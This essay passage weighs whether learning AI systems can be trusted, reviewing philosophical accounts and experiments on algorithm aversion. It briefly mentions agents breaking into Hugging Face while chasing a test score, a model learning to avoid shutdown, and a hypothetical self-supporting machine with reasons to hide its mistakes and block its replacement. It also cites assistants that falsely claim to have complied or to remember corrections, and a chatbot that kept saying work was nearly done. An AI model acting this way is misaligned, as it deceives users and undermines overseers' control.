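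Karen Jones first held a view close to Baier's, that the trusted person is moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. In later work, quoted in Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), Jones described trustworthy people as treating the fact that others count on them as a reason to act accordingly. This is the demand that trained systems come closest to meeting, at least in their behaviour. A researcher could ask a model about the dose of a drug, first out of curiosity and then adding that someone will take whatever dose it gives. If the second answer is consistently more careful, the person's dependence has affected the answer, and training could strengthen that effect. The model might still be reproducing how careful pharmacists write, without treating anyone's dependence as a reason. Telling these two possibilities apart would take the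 kind of evidence Dung asks for, such as whether the model adjusts sensibly when it learns that the person has misunderstood what it can do.

### Whether trust needs an agent with its own concerns

The best-known argument against trusting machines is that they have no concerns of their own. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of its own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning behind this charge before rejecting it:

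1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or respects moral obligations to that person.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, an AI system is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Like a calculator, and unlike a swindler, it isn't the kind of thing that can be either.

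Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by listing what trust involves. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But it cannot betray them, and it has neither goodwill nor a sense of what it owes them. Some theorists drop these last requirements and treat trust as a rational prediction. Ryan replies with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his good behaviour without trusting him.

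The example is convincing, so the argument depends mainly on its second premise. Ryan supports this premise partly by saying that a machine's emotional responses are defined and programmed in advance. That fits a scripted chatbot much better than a trained model, whose responses nobody writes beforehand. He also says that a machine feels nothing, so its decisions don't matter to it. This reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the responses came about. But it isn't an argument about learning, because a machine that learned exactly as a child does would still fail Ryan's test if it felt nothing.

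Ryan says we can be disappointed, but not betrayed, by a computer that won't start, an elevator that is out of order, or a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work. Yet the dog learns throughout its life, keeps itself alive and certainly has concerns of its own, so it satisfies the biologists' conditions for having its own goals. If Ryan is right, learning as a living agent is not enough for trust, and a machine that learned in this way could fall short for the same reason as the dog.

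Many dog owners will disagree with him and say that they do trust their dogs. They are probably thinking of the dog's affection and loyalty, which fit Baier's account quite well. But then the trust depends on affection, and learning matters only if affection can't arise in any other way. The biological argument might supply that link, by holding that nothing can matter to a system that has nothing to lose. Ryan's argument is a fairly strong objection to trusting present systems, since nobody has shown that they care about anyone, but it is incomplete as an argument from the way they learn.

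Hatherley also argues that we can blame a doctor whose careless diagnosis kills a patient, but when an AI system makes the same mistake, we look to its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. This describes current practice well and doesn't require any view about what machines feel. It also explains why the choice of words matters to sceptics such as Ryan, who worries that if people call the system trustworthy, the companies that make and use it can more easily avoid responsibility.

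### Trust in a weaker sense

Georg Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI partly by appealing to ordinary speech. According to *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), they argue that people talk of trusting bridges, cars and institutions, and that a word's meaning is usually its use. Hatherley replies that people also say "jealous" when they mean "envious", and that being common doesn't make a confusion correct. That doesn't settle the matter, because common usage does change what words mean. But even if "trust" properly covers cars, Brendan's attitude to his doctor still differs from his attitude to his car, and the sceptics are asking about his attitude to his doctor.

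Starke and colleagues also argue that a medical system is an agent of a sort. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which landlords used in the early twentieth century. After unlocking the front door, a tenant had to push the key through to the other side and lock the door behind her before she could remove it. The key influenced what people did, and a program that recommends treatments does too, in a much more complicated way. Hatherley replies that this kind of influence doesn't give an object motives or obligations. He seems right. If a key can be an agent, this sense of "agent" is too broad to support Brendan's kind of trust.

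Others have proposed simpler conditions for turning reliance into trust. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues hold that a doctor trusts a system if she relies on it without continuing to check how well it works. C. Thi Nguyen similarly holds that we trust what we have stopped questioning, which can include a climbing rope or the ground under our feet. These accounts describe a real and sometimes dangerous state of mind, but as Hatherley points out, they also imply that Stan trusts the homeowner once he stops watching her house.

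Zanotti and colleagues accept that present systems lack motives and obligations, but propose a separate notion of trust for AI. As in trust between people, the trusted party must be reliable, reliability alone is not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable. If you climb a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it, her obligation not to let go on purpose gives you some assurance beyond her strength. In an AI system, fairness, transparency and human oversight would provide the extra assurance. A good average is not enough, since some programs that detect skin cancer did very well in tests but performed much worse on dark skin.

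These are sensible requirements for a medical program, and regulators need some word for them. However, unlike the colleague, a program that is fair because its makers collected better data doesn't owe anyone fairness. Metzinger could accept every requirement on the list and object only to the name. Whether the system learns as an agent also makes no difference under this weaker notion, though its makers would need to check its fairness again after each change.

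Alvarado (2022) narrows the claim further in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, arguing that if we trust AI at all, we should trust it only as a provider of information. He leaves open whether it deserves even that. On his view, someone could trust a chatbot's account of the French Revolution without supposing that the chatbot cares about her. Alvarado takes his definition of this kind of trust from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt. But according to Koskinen, Wilholt also held that scientists who use one another's results have to trust one another's value judgements, because research involves choosing between different risks.

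The same is true of a program that only provides information. Suppose it labels a skin lesion "suspicious" if it estimates the chance of cancer at more than 10%. Raising the threshold to 30% would spare many healthy people a biopsy but miss more cancers. A patient who accepts the label also accepts somebody's judgement of how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. People usually choose the threshold, so even trust in information depends partly on them.

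### Trusting the people behind the system

Many sceptics therefore say that we rely on the system and trust the people responsible for it. Ryan gives the example of eBay auctions, where users rely on the algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud. Philip Nickel's view is close to this. He says a doctor trusts a program if she gives it discretion over something valuable and expects it to do its job, but she directs the moral side of that expectation at its makers. Hatherley concludes that Nickel has described trust in the makers and reliance on the program.

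Viehoff raises a neglected difficulty for this view. If people can't trust a machine, they can't distrust it either, as Giubilini says outright, so they lose a natural way of objecting to it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that predicts illness and has passed every independent check. If a health insurer uses it to set premiums, a customer still has good reason for distrust, because the insurer makes money when the program overestimates her risk. Sceptics can reply that she distrusts the insurer rather than the program, which is true and more useful, since it identifies whom she should complain to.

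It is less obvious that people can trust a company. Companies may not be capable of goodwill, and Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. She held that trust in individuals depends on commitments, and *Trusting groups* (2023) answers her by applying a version of that idea to groups. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) similarly argues that commitments and their fulfilment explain trust in politics better than moral character does. A company can promise to test its product and to compensate people it harms, and others can hold it to that promise even if everyone who made the promise has left.

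A product that learns makes this harder. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns and acts by itself, nobody controls it well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker couldn't excuse a crash by saying the car made its own decision. His reply is correct but incomplete. A dog's owner doesn't choose whom it bites, but did choose to keep it and let it off the lead. Similarly, a company that lets a system learn from its users is responsible for that decision and for supervising the results. Trusting the company then means trusting its continuing supervision as well as its original design.

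Supervising a system requires some understanding of it, and Koskinen thinks this requirement poses a serious problem in science. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust one another. They may also rely on an instrument they don't understand, as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. But some AI applications reach their results in ways that no one can fully follow. Koskinen concludes that the usual account of trust in science doesn't yet cover such systems. Her argument applies whether or not the system keeps learning, because a model with fixed parameters can be just as hard to understand.

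### Trust as a way of teaching

The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that trusting people and holding them to account helps them learn to be trustworthy. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves a new assistant in charge for an afternoon. The assistant sees that he is counting on her and tries to live up to it. If she closes early to meet a friend, she learns from his annoyance what he expected and that it mattered, and she may act differently next time. McLeod (2020), in *Notes to Trust*, calls trusting someone in order to make them more trustworthy "therapeutic trust", and says that it can begin with very little evidence.

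A model with fixed parameters can't learn from trust in this way. It can apologize for a mistake and avoid it for the rest of the conversation, but the next user gets the same model as before. If trusting something means treating it as able to learn from our trust, such a model is a poor candidate for trust.

The objection weakens if the system keeps notes or its developers update it from feedback, as Cursor does, because a complaint can then teach the model something. But that complaint is one of a great many, so each new version reflects what users in general disliked, and one person's trust or disappointment has hardly any effect.

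Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and a human assistant whose employer shouts at her for every mistake may learn to hide her mistakes. Learning to avoid blame therefore doesn't distinguish machines from people.

A better distinction is that people can judge the criticism they receive. The assistant might answer that the shopkeeper never told her the closing time, and he might agree and apologize. People can also refuse to cooperate. According to McLeod (2015), in *Notes to Trust*, people will refuse to live up to someone's trust if they see that it is only a cunning attempt to make them behave in a certain way. A model cannot refuse like this, because gradient descent changes its parameters even if the model could have given a good reason to leave them alone. A developer could let the model comment on proposed changes and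 consider its comments, which would bring training somewhat closer to holding a person to account. But this would be only a formality unless the model responded to reasons.

Besides, McGeer's argument explains why trust is valuable better than it explains whom we can trust. Someone can tell a secret to a dying friend, who will have no chance to become more trustworthy as a result. We also trust strangers to give us directions and never see them again. If we can trust people who won't learn from our trust, a machine's inability to learn from it doesn't by itself rule out trusting the machine, though doing so would lack one of the benefits of trusting a person.

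### What a track record can support

The third argument is about prediction, and it applies to reliance as much as to trust. A good record is evidence about the future only if the learner stays the same in the respects that matter and keeps meeting similar cases. The argument doesn't depend on whether machines are agents.

Suppose a system has handled 1,000 cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be about 5% (0.997 to the power of 1,000), so a user can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This assumes that the cases were independent and had the same error rate. If the company has changed the model after every 100 cases, only the last 100 are certain to be evidence about the current version. An error rate of 3% would produce 100 successes in a row about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100), so from those cases alone the user can be fairly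 confident only that the rate is below 3%, a limit ten times as high as before.

This is the most cautious way to count. The first 900 cases are still relevant if the versions are similar, but the user can't tell from the record how similar they are. Average scores may not help her much either, since they can hide the kind of losses Cho and colleagues found.

People change too. A surgeon with a thousand successful operations may adopt a new technique or start drinking. We still use her record because we know a good deal about how surgeons change. For example, learning a new technique doesn't normally make them forget anatomy. We have much less experience of how catastrophic forgetting affects a neural network. This is a reason to trust the surgeon more, but the difference is one of degree rather than kind, since better training methods and more testing would reduce it.

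The argument also favours some machines over people. A model with fixed parameters no longer learns, so its record should be a good guide to its future performance as long as the cases and the rest of its input don't change much. Paaßen and colleagues make the related point that it can be appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them. A living learner changes all the time. If trust were only prediction from past performance, learning during use would usually be a reason to trust something less.

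The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, says that we judge reliability by past performance but can place trust that goes beyond the evidence. For example, enemies sometimes sign a peace treaty even though both have broken earlier agreements and each has every reason to expect the worst. She adds that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements of reliability but may differ over whom to trust.

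Commitments help explain why it can be reasonable to trust someone beyond the evidence. If a friend promises to drive you to hospital next month, she is meant to keep the promise even if she no longer wants to, so you have a reason to count on her that doesn't depend on her staying the same. It isn't clear that a changing AI system can make such a commitment itself, but the company that makes it can promise that every version will pass certain tests and that it will withdraw any version that fails. This promise partly makes up for what the system's track record lacks, if people can trust the company to keep it.

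### A machine with something to lose

Potter's employer has an excellent record, but his staff would be unwise to expect the same behaviour if the law changed. To rely on the record of a being with its own interests, we also need the circumstances that gave it a reason to behave well to stay the same. This complicates the hope that machines would become fit for trust if they had concerns of their own. Zanotti and colleagues allow that a future machine with intentions, consciousness and free will would arguably be trustworthy or untrustworthy, though they regard such machines as conjecture. Trust applies partly because the trusted party could be untrustworthy, and anything that can have goodwill towards us can also have ill will.

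Suppose a machine that reads medical scans has to earn its own upkeep, somewhat like OpenLife's agents, but with nobody to rescue it. The hospital pays it for every scan, and if its income stops, it falls apart permanently. It has reasons of its own to recommend unnecessary scans, conceal its mistakes and keep the hospital from buying a better machine. An ordinary program has no such reasons, though its owner may have some of them, as Paaßen and colleagues' insurer does. A patient of the self-supporting machine has to worry about the machine's interests as well as the owner's.

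The machine would also have reasons to treat patients well, since hospitals would stop paying for bad diagnoses. The political scientist Russell Hardin thought trust depends on this kind of overlap, in which the trusted person's own interests include ours. But he also required that the trusted person take our interests into account because they are ours. A machine that treated patients well only to keep hospitals paying would fail that condition. If people controlled it by threatening to switch it off, they would be in the position of the employer's staff, able to rely on its good behaviour for as long as the threat worked.

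A machine could have something to lose and still lack goodwill. A bacterium can die, but nobody would trust it. To be trustworthy in Baier's sense, the machine would have to care about someone besides itself. Its users would struggle to tell whether it did, because if seeming kind helped it survive, it would have a reason to seem kind either way. People have the same problem with one another, but they also have laws, long acquaintance and some sense, from their own experience, of what other people are like. They would have much less to rely on with an entirely new kind of creature.

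Machines with nothing at stake can still do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were probably pursuing a test score. A program trained to value actions for their consequences could also learn to avoid being switched off, because it can earn no reward afterwards. Still, deliberately giving a machine a stake in its own survival would add another source of conflict in return for only the possibility of trust. That seems a bad trade for reading scans, because a reliable program and a hospital that answers for mistakes already give patients most of what they need. It would be more tempting for a machine meant to be a friend or carer, because people may want its goodwill. Only a machine with concerns of its own could offer that, though having them would not guarantee goodwill.

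## Experiments on whether people trust systems that learn

Psychologists have tested whether signs that a program learns affect how much people trust or rely on it. Some measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust a program. Others measure reliance by recording what people do, such as whether they stake money on its forecasts. People's reliance on a program may not match their stated trust in it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, point out that time pressure can affect whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, and that many developers use AI assistants while distrusting their accuracy.

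### Losing confidence after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 people in all. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well past applicants had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts for the same applicants. Before the real task, some participants saw the model's results on 15 practice cases, some saw their own, some saw both and some had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for the next ten cases.

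People's errors on this task were 15–29% larger than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The reported test for the first study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between having seen both sets of forecasts and not choosing the model (0 would mean no effect). In the largest study, in which 1,036 people ranked US states by airline passengers, the same calculation gives only 0.15.

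Stated confidence in the model also fell, from 3.04 out of 5 among people with no practice to 2.49 among those who had seen only its forecasts, about the same as people's confidence in themselves. But most people who were equally confident in both still bet on the human forecaster, so the ratings alone would have understated the shift away from the model.

It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. In the airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right. It was still a mistake to prefer a forecaster who ranked about 2 exactly right.

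Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. They were probably right about this model, which the researchers had built in advance from past data. The rating suggests that an error might count for more against a program because we expect a person to improve after a mistake, whereas a program may look as if it will repeat the mistake forever.

### Watching a program improve

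Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this explanation with 452 people recruited online. Participants imagined managing a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate that affected their pay. They first gave their own figure, then saw an adviser's figure and could revise theirs. The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

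(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 5,000 calls, the adviser estimates 6,000 and the person settles on 5,600, the weight given to the advice is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%. The adviser was either "prediction software" or an "industry expert". Some participants first encountered the adviser in the ninth round, while others had seen its estimates and the true figures throughout the practice.

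| Average weight of advice | Adviser not seen before | Seen, without improving | Seen improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

People had no general aversion to software. They relied on it less after seeing it err, but the drop was much smaller if its errors shrank from round to round. The difference of about 24 percentage points is statistically significant but imprecise, because the two groups had only 70 and 89 members. Seeing the expert improve had no comparable effect, perhaps because people already assume that experts learn.

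Berger and colleagues made sure the improving software wasn't more accurate overall than the other version. Its error started at 12% and averaged 6.3% over the practice rounds, against 5.5% for the other version, and both ended at 4.5%. But the improving version was more accurate in the sixth and seventh rounds, so a participant who paid most attention to recent rounds had a reason to prefer it without thinking about learning.

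Neither version actually learned anything, because the researchers had fixed the estimates beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that people rely more on a program that appears to learn. It can't show whether the program deserves that extra reliance, because that depends on what the program will do next.

### Telling people that a program learns

Users seldom watch a system improve over eight rounds, but they often read a description of it. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven studies, five of which varied whether the description presented the algorithm as learning or improving. The table covers four of these, each with between 200 and 400 participants. The first two rows are about judging personality. In the last two rows, the trust ratings are about choosing romantic partners and the choices are about judging the quality of a work of art.

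| What participants read about the algorithm | Stated trust (1 to 7) | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 4.48 | 50.5% |
| Right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year | 5.00 | 66.3% |
| A "traditional analytical algorithm" (trust) or an "algorithm" (choice) | 4.47 | 43.6% |
| A "machine learning algorithm" | 5.05 | 66.7% |

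The alternative to the algorithm was a psychologist in the personality study and the participant's own judgement in the art study. Both kinds of description raised stated trust by about half a point and the share choosing the algorithm by 16 to 23 percentage points. Different people gave the ratings and made the choices, so we can't tell whether those who said they trusted the algorithm more also relied on it more.

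Participants could sensibly have preferred the algorithm with the improving record for its current accuracy, whatever they thought about learning. If it handled the same number of cases each month, an algorithm that was right 60% of the time over the first three months and 70% over the first six must have been right about 80% of the time in the second three. By the same reasoning, it was right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year.

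The label avoids this problem in the art study, where participants read nothing about past performance. But "machine learning" only describes how people made the program. Most programs made this way have fixed parameters once they are in use. If participants took the label to mean that the algorithm would go on learning from its mistakes, they relied on something it didn't promise. (In the partner study, the description said outright that the algorithm learned more with each mistake.)

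Later studies had similar results. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people did financial or healthcare tasks with money at stake. They used algorithms more when these were labelled as "learning". In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 905 people, whose preference for humans over AI shrank when both were improving, in fields from tattoo design to law.

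Participants treated change as reassuring, which is nearly the opposite of the cautious view that the track record of a changing system is a weaker basis for trust. Their reaction is understandable, because the change they saw or read about was always for the better. Neither Berger's software nor Reich's algorithms lost one ability while improving at another, as neural networks do in catastrophic forgetting. An experiment that included such losses would be a better guide to how people would treat a real system that learns in use.

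The ratings also don't measure the kind of trust that Brendan has in his doctor. Participants gave the improving algorithm 5.00 and a psychologist with the same record 4.97 when asked how far they trusted each to evaluate personality traits, which is mostly a question about competence. Someone could give both the same score and feel betrayed only by the psychologist.

### Assistants that argue their case

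Unlike a column of forecasts, a chatbot can defend its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when a language model is repeatedly right or wrong. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the researchers had the model always argue for the correct answer, always argue for the wrong one, or argue for each half the time. The students learned the correct answer after every discussion.

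With this feedback, helpful models persuaded people 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. In a second experiment, without feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The questions were hard. In an earlier test, people choosing between two answers got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Users who know a subject well would presumably notice more of a model's errors.

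People relied heavily on the assistants from the start and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, people relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time, so these users were not generally averse to machines.

The models in these experiments didn't learn from one discussion to the next, but the results still affect what we can conclude about learning. Berger's participants could see the software improve because they found out the true number of calls after each round. People who ask a chatbot about a contract or a rash may never find out whether the answer was right, so they can't easily tell whether the system is improving and have to judge by other signs, such as whether it remembers them.

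### Memory, and errors after long use

People like systems that remember them. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 people rated robots with long-term memory higher than robots without it for recall, awareness of their preferences and, by a smaller margin, natural conversation. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), users' average rating of a companion program's helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Their opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the 14 days.

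The paper connects the shorter messages with users' growing familiarity with how the program responds, and credits memory with making it feel more personal. Users might instead have been counting on the program to know their situation already. Another study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), asked 24 students over ten daily sessions about such things as how comfortable they felt disclosing personal matters. But people can feel comfortable with a program without following its advice. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that people talk to aloud, warns that long-term effects on reliance are hard to infer from a rating after one session, and suggests following the same users over time while recording changes in what the agent remembers.

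The evidence about errors over longer periods is mixed. According to *When Algorithms Err* (2023), an error soon after people start using an algorithm causes a large, lasting drop in their reliance on it, while a later error causes a smaller, temporary one. The timing hardly mattered when users had more control over how to use the predictions. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), 87 people made a series of forecasts and showed no aversion immediately after bad advice. The drop that Dietvorst and colleagues observed is therefore not inevitable, and some of it may reverse with use.

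Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. A medical student's chatbot invented a figure in some investment advice. When he demanded to know how it would avoid doing so again, it answered with a fire emoji. He said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," and he kept using the chatbot too.

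His case shows very clearly that reliance can differ from stated trust. It doesn't show how common his attitude is, since the researchers recruited people who used chatbots every day and would have missed anyone who had stopped using them after an error.

### When users think they have taught the model

The student's demand would have made sense if he had been talking to an employee. With a fixed model, a correction outlasts the conversation only if the product stores it or the company later uses it in training. Many users don't know which of these happens. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people thought a chatbot's memory lasted for only one conversation, others thought of it as an extension of the training data, and many admitted they didn't understand it.

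O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such beliefs in 11,429 conversations about programming from 2023 and 2024. They found 450 in which the user seemed to expect something the assistant couldn't do, such as opening a web page or remembering an earlier session. Some of these users may only have been testing the assistant, and many newer products do have memory. The assistant's responses are a more lasting problem, because it clearly refused in only a minority of cases and sometimes responded as though it had complied. A false promise to remember a correction is particularly hard to detect, because the user can't check it until another day.

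Suppose an assistant drafts invoices and puts the wrong payment deadline on 20 in every 100. Its user checks them all and catches nine errors in ten, so 2 in 100 go out wrong. One day she corrects the assistant, which apologizes and gets the rest of that day's invoices right. She concludes that it has learned and stops checking. If the next conversation starts without any record of the correction, the assistant will make as many errors as it did before, but 20 in 100 invoices will go out wrong instead of 2, because she believed it had learned and no longer checks them.

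*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists this kind of overtrust among the risks of misunderstanding a model's memory, and recommends asking where a product stores information and how the product reuses it. If the invoicing assistant does save the correction, the user has some reason to check less. But the saved note will be wrong if the deadline later changes, and *Voice Agents* warns that outdated assumptions can persist unnoticed in personalized systems.

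Researchers could measure the danger directly by giving all users the same assistant with fixed parameters, telling only half of them that their corrections would not carry over to the next conversation, and counting how many repeated errors each group missed.
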